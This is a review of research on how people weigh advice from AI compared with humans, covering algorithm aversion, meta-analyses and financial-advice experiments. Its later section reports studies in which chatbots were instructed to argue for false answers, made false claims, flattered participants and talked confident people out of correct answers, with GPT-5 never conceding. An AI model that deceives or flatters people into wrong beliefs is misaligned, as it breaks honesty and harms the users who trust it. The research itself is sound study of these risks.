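Participants who were almost sure moved further than those in the middle, which is the reverse of what standard probability theory predicts. Suppose the AI is three times as likely to display "Over 21" for someone who is over 21 as for someone who isn't. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a participant who starts at 50% should move to 75%, a change of 25 points. One who starts at 5% should move only to about 14%, because it takes much more evidence to overturn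 a near-certainty.

The researchers found that other models fit better. In one, people treat "More likely Over 21" as a condition their belief has to meet. If they already think the person is probably over 21, they have no reason to change their estimate, and if they don't, they move it part of the way toward meeting the condition. On average, people stopped responding to an "over 21" recommendation once their own probability was above about 62%. Individuals varied, and fewer than half clearly showed such a cut-off in their own results.

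These results are weak evidence that AI easily overturns firm convictions. A participant who sets a slider to 5% after a brief look at a stranger's face may be much less certain than the number suggests, and has no personal stake in the stranger's age. Someone who has spent a year planning to leave a job may hold their beliefs about that decision much more firmly.

Kovach and colleagues did not include a human advisor, and they say they did not design the experiment to show whether people update differently on AI advice. Their results are another reason to compare advisors only when the advice is equally far from people's first answers. The same patterns appeared whether or not participants had received details of the AI's training and accuracy, so they don't seem to depend on people not knowing how good the AI is.

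### Preferring one advisor and using both

The advisor people say they want doesn't predict how they use the advice. In three experiments published in 2026, the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes asked more than 1,250 people whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI. Most chose the human, according to Antipov (2026), *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news report on the research. Participants, who could win or lose real money, then made a provisional investment decision. The researchers randomly assigned each of them a human or an AI advisor, showed them the advisor's recommendation, and let them change how much to invest.

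In all three experiments, the AI's advice changed decisions about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to say they wanted a human advisor, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how useful a particular piece of advice looks. Kappes sees the same contradiction outside the laboratory, where concern about AI is growing in Britain and the United States while more people use it for study, work and their private lives. Young people use AI more than older people do but view it more negatively.

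*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a research poster, reports two early studies. In the first, 138 participants made 32 investment decisions, and in the second, 578 participants made 26. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI advisor) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning indifference. The average in the first study was 56.78, a slight preference for humans. The average weight of advice was 0.43, close to the 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, and did not differ between AI and human advisors. The second study replicated these results.

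A rough calculation suggests that the study of 578 participants, which found no difference, would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as Logg's 0.15 but could easily have missed one of 0.03 or 0.04. If people's weights varied as much as they did in Logg's first experiment, a comparison between two halves of the participants would have a margin of error of about 0.06.

The result is less paradoxical because the average preference was small. A lean of 7 points on a 100-point scale is unlikely to have much effect on how people invest. People who strongly preferred humans did give more weight to human advice, and those who strongly preferred AI gave more weight to AI advice. Musso (2024), in a conference abstract with the same title, nevertheless concludes that preference and use are independent. It would be more accurate to say that mild preferences, which are the most common kind,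 have little effect on use.

The two questions also involve different judgements. Stating a preference means comparing advisers, while someone who has just received a recommendation only has to decide whether it is any good. A person who would rate a human adviser 8 out of 10 and an AI 7 will always say they prefer the human, but has good reason to listen to both. Consistent with this, Musso's poster reports that participants' intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between the two sources did.

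The same gap appears in forecasting, where people's preference for human or algorithmic advice does not predict whether or how they use it (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023). People can also approve of an advisor but not follow the advice. Logg and colleagues cite evidence that people stick to their intuitive judgments even when they recognise that another judgment is more likely to be correct. Surveys about trust in AI are therefore a poor guide to its influence, whether they find high or low trust.

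Preferences probably matter more outside these experiments than in them. Musso and Kappes assigned the advisors at random, so a participant who disliked AI might still get its advice. In ordinary life, that person can avoid asking an AI. A preference for humans may therefore affect which advisor people consult, even if it has little effect on how much weight they give the advice.

The researchers did not examine whether the AI's investment advice was accurate or profitable, so their results can't show whether 0.43 was too much or too little.

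### Which human the AI is up against

Some experiments find that people respond less to AI advice than to human advice. Francesco Stradi and Gertjan Verdickt showed 3,600 people in the United States forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or a combination of the two for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Participants preferred the human forecasts, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024). They shifted their own expectations toward whatever forecast they saw, but less when AI had contributed to it. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts.

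The study measured what people expected the market to do, while Musso and Kappes measured how much money people put into an investment. That may explain part of the difference, since someone can revise an expectation without acting on it. The human advisor was also a professional analyst. People who give an analyst's forecast more weight than an AI's may do so because they think, rightly or wrongly, that the analyst is more accurate, rather than because they dislike machines.

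Most studies compare AI with human advisors who have no special knowledge. In Logg's experiments, the human advice came from a crowd of earlier participants or one anonymous stranger, and in Osaka it usually came from another student. People tend to favor AI advice over advice from people like these. Results were mixed when the human advisors were linguists, and people relied less on AI than on stock analysts. Logg and colleagues argue that comparisons between an algorithm and an expert are hard to interpret because there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves. Without one, researchers can't call it a bias when people follow a doctor more than a computer.

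Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes two reasons for avoiding an algorithm. People may believe it is less able than a human, or they may dislike choosing it even when they think it is equally good. More information about accuracy should help only with the first. In a preregistered online experiment, Antoniou asked people to evaluate answers to factual and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written the answers. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This counts against a general dislike of algorithms, although rating an answer requires much less commitment than staking savings on it.

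The results differ again when the human advisor is someone close. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes scenario experiments in which people chose between a bond fund and a riskier emerging-markets fund. Participants were more likely to listen to their romantic partner, or to a partner who had used AI, than to an AI alone. Feeling that the advisor cared about their financial well-being mattered more than confidence in the advisor's ability to analyse data. The situations were imagined, so the experiments show what people think they would do, but they include a relationship with the advisor, which the standard judge-advisor experiment leaves out.

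A partner who cares about someone's finances isn't necessarily good at choosing funds, so people in an experiment like this may be giving the partner's advice too much weight when they judge which fund will do better. But the partner knows things the AI doesn't about how much risk the household can tolerate, and will also have to live with the result.

### Advice from a human who uses AI

Many advisors now use AI, so the choice is often between AI alone and a person who uses it. Verdickt (2024), in *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which uses AI to reduce biases in its analysts' stock market predictions.

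Stradi and Verdickt found that involving AI made an analyst's forecast less influential. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) found the opposite in a Canadian experiment on how people divide their money between investments. Participants received a suggestion from a human, an AI or a human using an AI tool, and they followed the human using AI most closely. The allocations of people in that group deviated from the suggestion 9% less than those of people advised by a human alone and 6% less than those of people advised by an AI alone. This implies that people followed the AI only about 3% more closely than the human.

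The two designs don't clearly explain why AI weakened the human's influence in one study and strengthened it in the other. People may think that forecasting an index depends on an analyst's judgment, while dividing up a portfolio is closer to calculation, where a tool helps. It may also matter that the American participants stated expectations and the Canadian participants chose an allocation. The safer generalisation from the financial studies is that people trust humans with AI more than AI alone. The studies give less support to any claim about how trust in humans with AI compares with trust in humans alone.

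The evidence closest to a real decision comes from a large European savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), researchers gave the bank's customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker, who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, although the banker made it neither better nor worse. This helps customers who would otherwise ignore good AI advice, but a banker who approved bad AI advice could also make customers more likely to follow it.

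Researchers at the University of Bayreuth (2026) varied both the source and the quality of advice, which is necessary for testing whether people resist bad advice from one source better than from another. Participants chose between investment providers, one of which was always cheaper overall, though this was hard to spot. They decided alone or with help from an AI chatbot, a bank's AI chatbot or a human financial adviser, and earned more for better decisions. The researchers controlled whether each adviser recommended the cheaper provider or gave a biased recommendation. They found that AI could help people considerably, but only when its advice was correct.

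## What raises or lowers reliance on an AI advisor

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that people favour AI over humans only when they think both that the AI is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require tailoring to an individual. It tested whether this explains why people favour AI in some experiments and humans in others, using 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

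Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). If one group rated an AI and another rated a human, and the ratings followed bell curves, a random member of the AI group would give a higher rating than a random member of the human group about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's future sales and for working out which period a painting comes from.

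The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the results into four kinds of task. The table shows these results without eight outliers. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI.

| Type of task | Average effect | Range expected to contain 80% of new results |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, tailoring unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, tailoring necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
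| AI less capable, tailoring necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, tailoring unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Most major personal decisions require advice tailored to the person, so when the AI is capable, they fall in the second row, which is based on only 27 effect sizes. The ranges in the other rows are wide, so the two conditions leave much of the variation in results unexplained. A new study could easily find aversion to AI advice even on a task that suits AI.

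A group of coders, rather than the participants, rated capability and tailoring, so the analysis shows which kinds of task are associated with aversion but not what each participant was thinking. The most recent articles date from 2022, so the results describe how people responded to systems that came before ChatGPT.

Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. It was also stronger when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and when each participant encountered only the AI or only the human advisor. Appreciation was stronger in countries with low unemployment, while aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. These country differences are correlations, and other differences between the countries could explain them.

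The finding about robots is doubtful, because another large meta-analysis found the reverse. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found that robots drew the most negative responses of any form of AI. The average effect across all forms was −0.21, a mild aversion, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. It also shrank over the two decades of research to near zero in the most recent years, particularly when people judged performance or competence. The −0.50 in the first meta-analysis therefore probably overestimates people's current aversion to AI.

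### The task

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argue in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. Their evidence comes from four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. In one study, according to Boston University's summary, they ran two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One only mentioned the advice, and the other also said that objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. People were more likely to click on the second.

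Since the task was the same in both advertisements, the wording must have made the difference. But the second advertisement also claimed that the method works, so it may have made the advice seem more accurate as well as more objective. Clicking on an advertisement is free, and doesn't show that anyone would follow the advice.

In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo and his colleagues explain that consumers think machines are capable of logic but not emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks that people approach with emotion or intuition. Consistent with this, making an algorithm's emotional abilities seem more human led people to use it more for subjective tasks.

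The effect of task subjectivity hasn't held up well in other studies. Logg's participants gave more weight to an "algorithm" than to other people even when predicting how someone would judge a potential romantic partner. For the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, thirteen coders rated how much logic and how much emotion 93 decision contexts involved, and these ratings did not predict where people would favour AI. A task's subjectivity may matter mainly because it changes how capable people think the AI is.

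Task difficulty has a more consistent but small effect. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked 1,500 people across three experiments to estimate the number of people in photographs. Participants received advice labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 ...". In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct answer.

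In the first experiment, participants gave advice of either kind about 0.15 more weight when the photograph was difficult. They also gave advice 0.11 more weight when it was labeled "algorithm". When the photograph was difficult and the label said "algorithm", the weight rose by a further 0.036, and this extra effect was between 0.035 and 0.038 in all three experiments. It would move someone whose first guess was 100 people away from the advice fewer than four people closer to it. Difficulty therefore makes people more open to advice, and the increase is only slightly larger for an algorithm's advice.

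Even this small effect conflicts with earlier work. Bogert and colleagues cite Logg's study, in which difficulty did not affect algorithm appreciation, and another in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks got harder. People may also expect a computer to be good at counting heads in a crowd. Deciding whether to leave a job is difficult for other reasons, such as not knowing what one will want in five years, and there is no equivalent of the 5,000 pictures used to train the counting algorithm.

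### The judge's expertise and confidence

In Logg's study, 70 national security experts relied less on an algorithm than lay people did. Being good at the task doesn't seem to be enough to cause this. In the experiments by Bogert and colleagues, people whose first guesses were more accurate did not differ reliably from others in how much they favoured the algorithm over the crowd. The first two experiments seemed to show such a difference, and the researchers preregistered a test of it for the third, but a few extreme answers had produced the apparent difference. Participants also gave the algorithm more weight than the crowd whether or not they were sure of their first guess.

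Experts may instead be reluctant to give up a forecast they have made themselves. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, point out that the usual experiment has people make their own forecast and then asks them to replace it. People know how they made their forecast and have put effort into it, so they might reject any replacement, whether it comes from an AI or a person.

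Kotzian and colleagues gave business practitioners two ready-made forecasts at the same time, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm. The practitioners used them to prepare a forecast for a superior and showed very little algorithm aversion. They suspected their superiors were more sceptical of algorithms than they were, but this did not affect what they used. Explaining how a forecast was made helped slightly, and about as much for a human's forecast as for an algorithm's.

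This survey experiment used an imagined company, so the practitioners had no job or budget at risk. Still, it suggests another explanation for Logg's result, because the experts in Logg's study made their own estimates before seeing the advice. Someone with twenty years in a profession may resist an AI's view of a career move mainly because they already have their own. If so, they would resist a colleague's view too.

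Experts can also be selective about which AI advice they accept. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, which combines two randomised experiments with a field study and interviews, found that whether investment professionals accepted an AI's advice depended on what it advised. They believed that AI could make good use of explicit knowledge, the kind that can be written down, but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, such as an experienced investor's feel for a deal.

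### The human alternative

In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) turned appreciation of AI advice into aversion by changing how they described the two advisors. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answered questions with a number from 0 to 100 and could revise each answer after seeing advice. In the first experiment, the advisor was either an AI or another worker, each described as having scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. Participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.57 and the worker's advice 0.45.

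In the second experiment, the human advisors were a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the "algorithm" was a combination of several workers' answers. Now the humans got 0.58 and the algorithm 0.45. A third experiment compared six descriptions:

| Advisor | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Group of experts | 0.69 |
| AI that outscored most earlier participants | 0.61 |
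| Randomly picked computer | 0.56 |
| Algorithm that combined workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Randomly picked person | 0.44 |
| Worker who outscored most earlier participants | 0.41 |

Comparing only the AI and the high-scoring worker would show algorithm appreciation, while comparing only the combined answers and the experts would show aversion. The weights vary more with the choice of human than with the choice of machine, differing by up to 0.28 among the three human advisors and only 0.10 among the three machines.

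The researchers generated this advice by raising or lowering each participant's first answer by a random number between 6 and 9, so none of it came from a real AI or expert. This kept the advice about equally far from everyone's first answer, which most comparisons of advisors fail to do. The advice also contained no information, yet people moved roughly halfway toward it.

The samples were small because many participants failed attention checks or gave answers that didn't fit the design. Hou and Jung kept 47 of 120 people in the first experiment, for which they had set the screening rules in advance, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. The second experiment also changed the descriptions of both the humans and the algorithm, so it can't show whether better humans or a worse algorithm reversed the result. Whether a question was creative or analytical made no reliable difference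 in the first two experiments, which is further evidence against a large effect of task type.

Participants also rated each advisor's competence, and these ratings statistically accounted for the whole difference in reliance between human and machine advisors in the first two experiments. But participants gave the ratings after using the advice. People who have just followed an advisor have a reason to call it competent, so their reliance may have partly influenced their ratings.

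### Stated accuracy and visible mistakes

A description like "expert" gives only a rough idea of how accurate an advisor is. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, tested how giving people accuracy figures affects their use of advice. Using the judge-advisor method, they compared human experts, algorithms and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgment. Accuracy information increased the use of advice from all three, and participants used the more accurate sources more, regardless of type.

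Accuracy figures can also remove or reverse a preference for humans. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, people gave human advice more weight than AI advice when the advisors were equally reliable. The difference disappeared when accuracy varied between advisors and participants could see it. Hou and Jung describe a reversal in nine studies by Bigman and Gray (2018) on moral decisions. People mostly preferred humans to make these decisions, but they preferred a medical computer system with a 95% success rate to a doctor with a 75% rate.

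Accuracy figures don't necessarily lead people to the right amount of reliance, though, as the dot experiment by Zonca and colleagues showed.

People may also have to be told that an AI is better, because they are slow to notice. The practitioners Kotzian and colleagues studied noticed when one human forecaster outperformed another, but an algorithm had to be ahead by much more before they thought it was better. This is a problem for major decisions, such as whether to move abroad, because no chatbot has a known success rate for advising on them.

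*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found no general preference for human advice, but bad advice reduced people's use of an automated advisor more than their use of a human one. In the third experiment by Bogert and colleagues, half of the advice was double the true number of people in the photograph. Participants gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and just over 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. The extra penalty for the algorithm was small, and participants still gave its advice more weight overall.

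A more recent attempt to reproduce algorithm aversion failed. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues' *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (2026) reports two preregistered studies in which participants saw feedback showing that an algorithm was good but not perfect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) had found that people abandon algorithms in this situation. Participants in the 2026 studies still gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

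People may have become more forgiving of algorithms since 2015, but the difference could also come from Dietvorst's forced-choice design, which can exaggerate a small loss of trust.

### The power to adjust the output

People are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people in a laboratory to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

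When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. That share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and to 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

In a second experiment, with 816 people online, participants were more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed made almost no difference. The model was chosen by 47% of those who couldn't change its forecasts, 71% of those who could change them by up to 10 or 5 points, and 68% of those limited to 2 points. A 2-point change can barely reduce an average error of 17.5 points, and participants with that limit changed the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average.

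Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, replicated the effect in Germany with share-price forecasts. They paid 157 students for accuracy, and the share who chose the algorithm rose from 44% to 69% when students could adjust each forecast by up to €5. In another group, students could choose how heavily the algorithm weighted market sentiment, and 58% chose the algorithm. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that control over the output works better than control over the input. But with only about 50 students per group, the gap between 58% and 69% could easily be due to chance.

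Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people see algorithms as better than humans on average but too rigid, and likely to be wrong in a particular case. Being able to step in makes that risk easier to accept. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55, but this category is broad and includes telling people how many others found the algorithm useful.

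The model in these experiments was a fixed formula, and most participants had to decide whether to use it before they saw its forecasts. Chatbot users can change or ignore any answer they get, so the closest comparison is a group in Dietvorst's first experiment who saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their own forecasts stayed fairly close to the model's, differing by 8 points on average, compared with 19 points for people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts.

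Being free to adjust the model's advice helped people because the model was better than they were. The same freedom could make a bad AI-endorsed plan more acceptable without making it much safer. For example, someone who changes the dates and budget in an AI's plan for a new business may feel that the plan is now their own, even though those changes don't address the business's lack of customers.

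### Advice from humans and AI together

Participants in the study by Cillo and colleagues thought human-in-the-loop systems would be more accurate than either algorithms or human experts, but they did not use the advice more. If people value both a machine's calculation and a human's judgment, they should give the most weight to advice that combines them.

Darrah and colleagues set out to show that hybrid advice, which combines human and algorithmic input, would reduce algorithm aversion. They gave everyone the same advice, changing only the label, and tried several ways of describing the combination. People never gave advice labeled as hybrid more weight than advice labeled as coming from an algorithm alone. They discounted advice less when they thought an algorithm had at least partly produced it than when they thought it was purely human.

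The financial studies were less consistent. Using AI made a human advisor slightly more influential in the Canadian experiment and less influential in the American one. People sometimes weigh joint advice differently from human or AI advice alone, but the direction of the difference varies. It may depend on which partner people think is adding something. An algorithm improves on an anonymous person's guess, and a banker can take responsibility for a recommendation in a way that software can't.

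Giving joint advice from a human and an AI no more weight than advice from an AI alone can be sensible. "Human and AI" might mean that someone checked every figure, or that someone glanced at the AI's answer and signed it. In the second case, the joint advice is only as good as the AI's.

### How much perceived competence explains

Hou and Jung argue that whether people show appreciation or aversion depends on a single factor, how competent each advisor seems relative to the other. This fits much of the evidence, including the effects of calling a human an expert and of stating an advisor's accuracy. Relative competence is also one of the two conditions in the *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis, and capability is among the main drivers of acceptance in Li, Lai and Wang's *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people. The effects of subjective and difficult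 tasks also fit if people think machines lack intuition but handle difficult counting tasks better than a crowd does.

If people avoid AI advice because they doubt a machine can handle subjective questions, that would explain why aversion has faded as AI has improved. Antoniou found no aversion in 2025, even though some of the questions were subjective. Participants in earlier studies may have had doubts that people today no longer share.

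People don't always rely more on advice they think is more accurate, and the clearest example is the effect of letting them adjust forecasts. In the first two experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, this raised use of the model by more than 20 percentage points, but the groups did not differ notably in how accurate they thought the model was or how confident they were in it. People wanted some control over the model for reasons other than its competence. By contrast, participants in a study by Cillo and colleagues expected joint advice to be the most accurate but used it no more than the other advice.

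Beliefs about competence also seem to affect behaviour differently for humans and machines. The practitioners studied by Kotzian and colleagues relied more on a human forecaster when they thought the human was better, but thinking that an algorithm was better did not have the same effect. Competence doesn't easily explain the preference for human advice when both advisors are equally reliable, unless participants didn't believe the reliability figures. Nor does it obviously explain why aversion to algorithms becomes more common when a mistake would have graver consequences, as Spiwoks and co-authors found.

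The need for tailoring is harder to classify. People favoured humans by 0.43 standard deviations on tasks where coders rated the AI as more capable but tailoring as necessary. This seems to contradict the competence account, but it may fit if people doubt that an AI is competent in their particular case, as a patient might when they want a doctor to consider their circumstances. If so, aversion should fall when an AI knows a lot about the person it advises. The older algorithms in the meta-analysis mostly worked from a few fixed inputs, whereas people can now tell a chatbot about their health, debts and family before asking for advice.

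## How chatbots win agreement in conversation

In most of the experiments described so far, the advice was a number or a single recommendation that participants could only accept, adjust or ignore. In a conversation, a chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and try another argument when the first one fails. If it knows about someone's health, debts and family, it can use those details to make its case. People can also question the chatbot, and may find a flaw they would have missed if they had seen only a number. Conversation could therefore make people either better or worse at telling good advice from bad.

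### Learning whether an advisor is any good

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were so hard that people got only about half right, as they would by guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The AI advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

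The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A "helpful" advisor argued for the right answer every time, an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer every time, and a "mixed" one for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

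In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, where their confidence averaged 21%, they switched to the helpful advisor's answer 95% of the time, the mixed advisor's 80% and the unhelpful advisor's 61%. The unhelpful advisor's four mistakes in a row reduced its influence, but most people still followed it. The researchers estimated that people this unsure would change their answer about 40% of the time by chance, so part of that 61% reflects guessing.

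The second experiment was the same, except that its 128 students never found out which answers were right. Without that feedback, the track record made no difference, and the three advisors won 90%, 88% and 89% of the final disagreements.

The third experiment made persuasion much harder. For each of the 420 students, the researchers chose as the final question the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so every student who switched gave up a correct one. The researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and also to have a conversation or see only a one-line hint that named the wrong answer as correct. The table shows how often students switched.

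| | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still talked 48% of the students out of an answer they were almost certain of. The advisor that had always been right persuaded 38%, and the difference could easily be chance.

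All of these switches count as over-reliance because the advice was wrong, but the 67% is easy to defend. Those students had just seen the advisor get four out of four questions right, and their own confidence was a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The 48% is more worrying because those students could only discover that the advisor was unreliable by spotting its errors themselves.

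Students did spot some of the false claims. During the first four conversations without feedback, the advisor won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But students who had heard only false claims were just as willing to believe the advisor in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. In the second experiment, students rated the unhelpful advisor as wrong more often than the helpful one but followed it just as much.

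People rarely get quick, clear feedback on major decisions, because the results can take years to appear and may have other causes. They do get it when they use a chatbot for small tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet. They learn something about the chatbot this way, but perhaps not much about how good its career advice is.

People also trusted the AI before it had any track record. In the fourth experiment, the AI won agreement in 83% of first conversations that began with a disagreement. After four correct answers, it won agreement in 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. A fairer comparison, which matched how often the AI argued for the correct answer, did find an increase from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned it in advance. The main effect of feedback was to lower trust when the AI made mistakes.

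These experiments measure how well people detect bad advice, not how often they receive it. GPT-4.5 gave wrong answers because the researchers had told it to, and it could answer the questions correctly otherwise. The students also had no financial reason to answer correctly, and their answers to questions such as whether a balloon drifts forward or backward in a car had no effect on their lives.

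### Why conversation is more persuasive than a hint

Across the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. Jones and colleagues think two separate effects may add up: people learn which source tends to be right, and arguments are more convincing than a bare answer. The results give little support to another explanation, that people develop a relationship with an advisor they can talk to and come to trust it more than they would a source of one-line answers. With feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too, and the increase was not reliably smaller than it was for conversations.

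The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using 386 adults recruited online. The human advisors were other participants, who had answered the questions and then had to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and they ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. These percentages measure agreement, not stated trust, and include conversations in which the two agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the gap was wider, at 83% for the AI and 50% for the human.

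A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisors. In the final conversation, people switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisors may have got less credit for being right because they explained their answers badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Someone who hears a correct answer defended like this has good reason to doubt the advisor, regardless of the advisor's track record.

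The experiment therefore compares GPT-5 with a stranger who had no particular knowledge and may have been defending an answer that wasn't their own. In Hou and Jung's studies, describing the human advisors as experts was enough to change which advisor people relied on more. A surgeon explaining an operation would presumably be more persuasive than the experiment's participants were on physics puzzles.

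### The advantage of being right

Debating a question at length might bring people closer to the truth, because a false position is harder to defend. The fourth experiment found some evidence for this. Human advisors won 65% of final disagreements when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while the AI won 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Being right appeared to help the AI less than it helped the humans, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

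Jones and colleagues then combined all four experiments, using only conversations in which the advisor's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The AI won 81% of disagreements when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. This advantage for the truth grew with the participant's confidence, from about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident to about 17 among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of that increase came from participants who were right, who became harder to persuade as their confidence rose. Confidence did much less to stop participants who were wrong from being persuaded by a correct argument.

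This is only slightly reassuring for someone facing a major decision, because people usually ask for advice when they are unsure, and the truth had almost no advantage then. Self-reported knowledge of the subject didn't help either. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire.

Participants in the earlier experiments had some protection because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false answer partway through and said that the participant was right. It did so in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to argue for a falsehood, even excluding some of the questions on which it gave in most often, which the researchers had removed. A model that is better at following instructions will also comply more reliably when told to argue for something false, and GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations.

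### Flattery

The researchers used another AI model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking that it agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Flattering the participant was the tactic most strongly associated with success. When GPT flattered someone in its first message, its odds of winning the disagreement were about 2.5 times as high, equivalent to the difference between a 50% chance and a 71% chance.

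The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the chatbots' success. A participant who opens in a friendly, open-minded way may attract compliments and also be easier to persuade. The researchers tried to adjust for how each participant began, but could only account for features they had coded, such as whether the participant disagreed or asked a question. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive although it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

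### An advisor people admired and did not follow

The advisors in these experiments were instructed to change people's minds, but ordinary chatbots are not. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a different result when they let a chatbot advise people freely on a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third decided without advice. Before the discussion, those who received advice stated how much they were thinking of giving. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisors.

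Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than human advisors by 0.92 standard deviations, which means a random person advised by the chatbot would give a higher rating than a random person advised by a human about 74% of the time. They also rated the chatbot as more rational and its advice as more convincing, by about as much. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while human advisors wrote about 65. The chatbot was also more likely to give facts about the charity, recommend an amount and explain why.

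None of this detectably changed planned donations. On average, people planned to give £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, although the study can't rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that the chatbot could have lowered donations by up to about £10, or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

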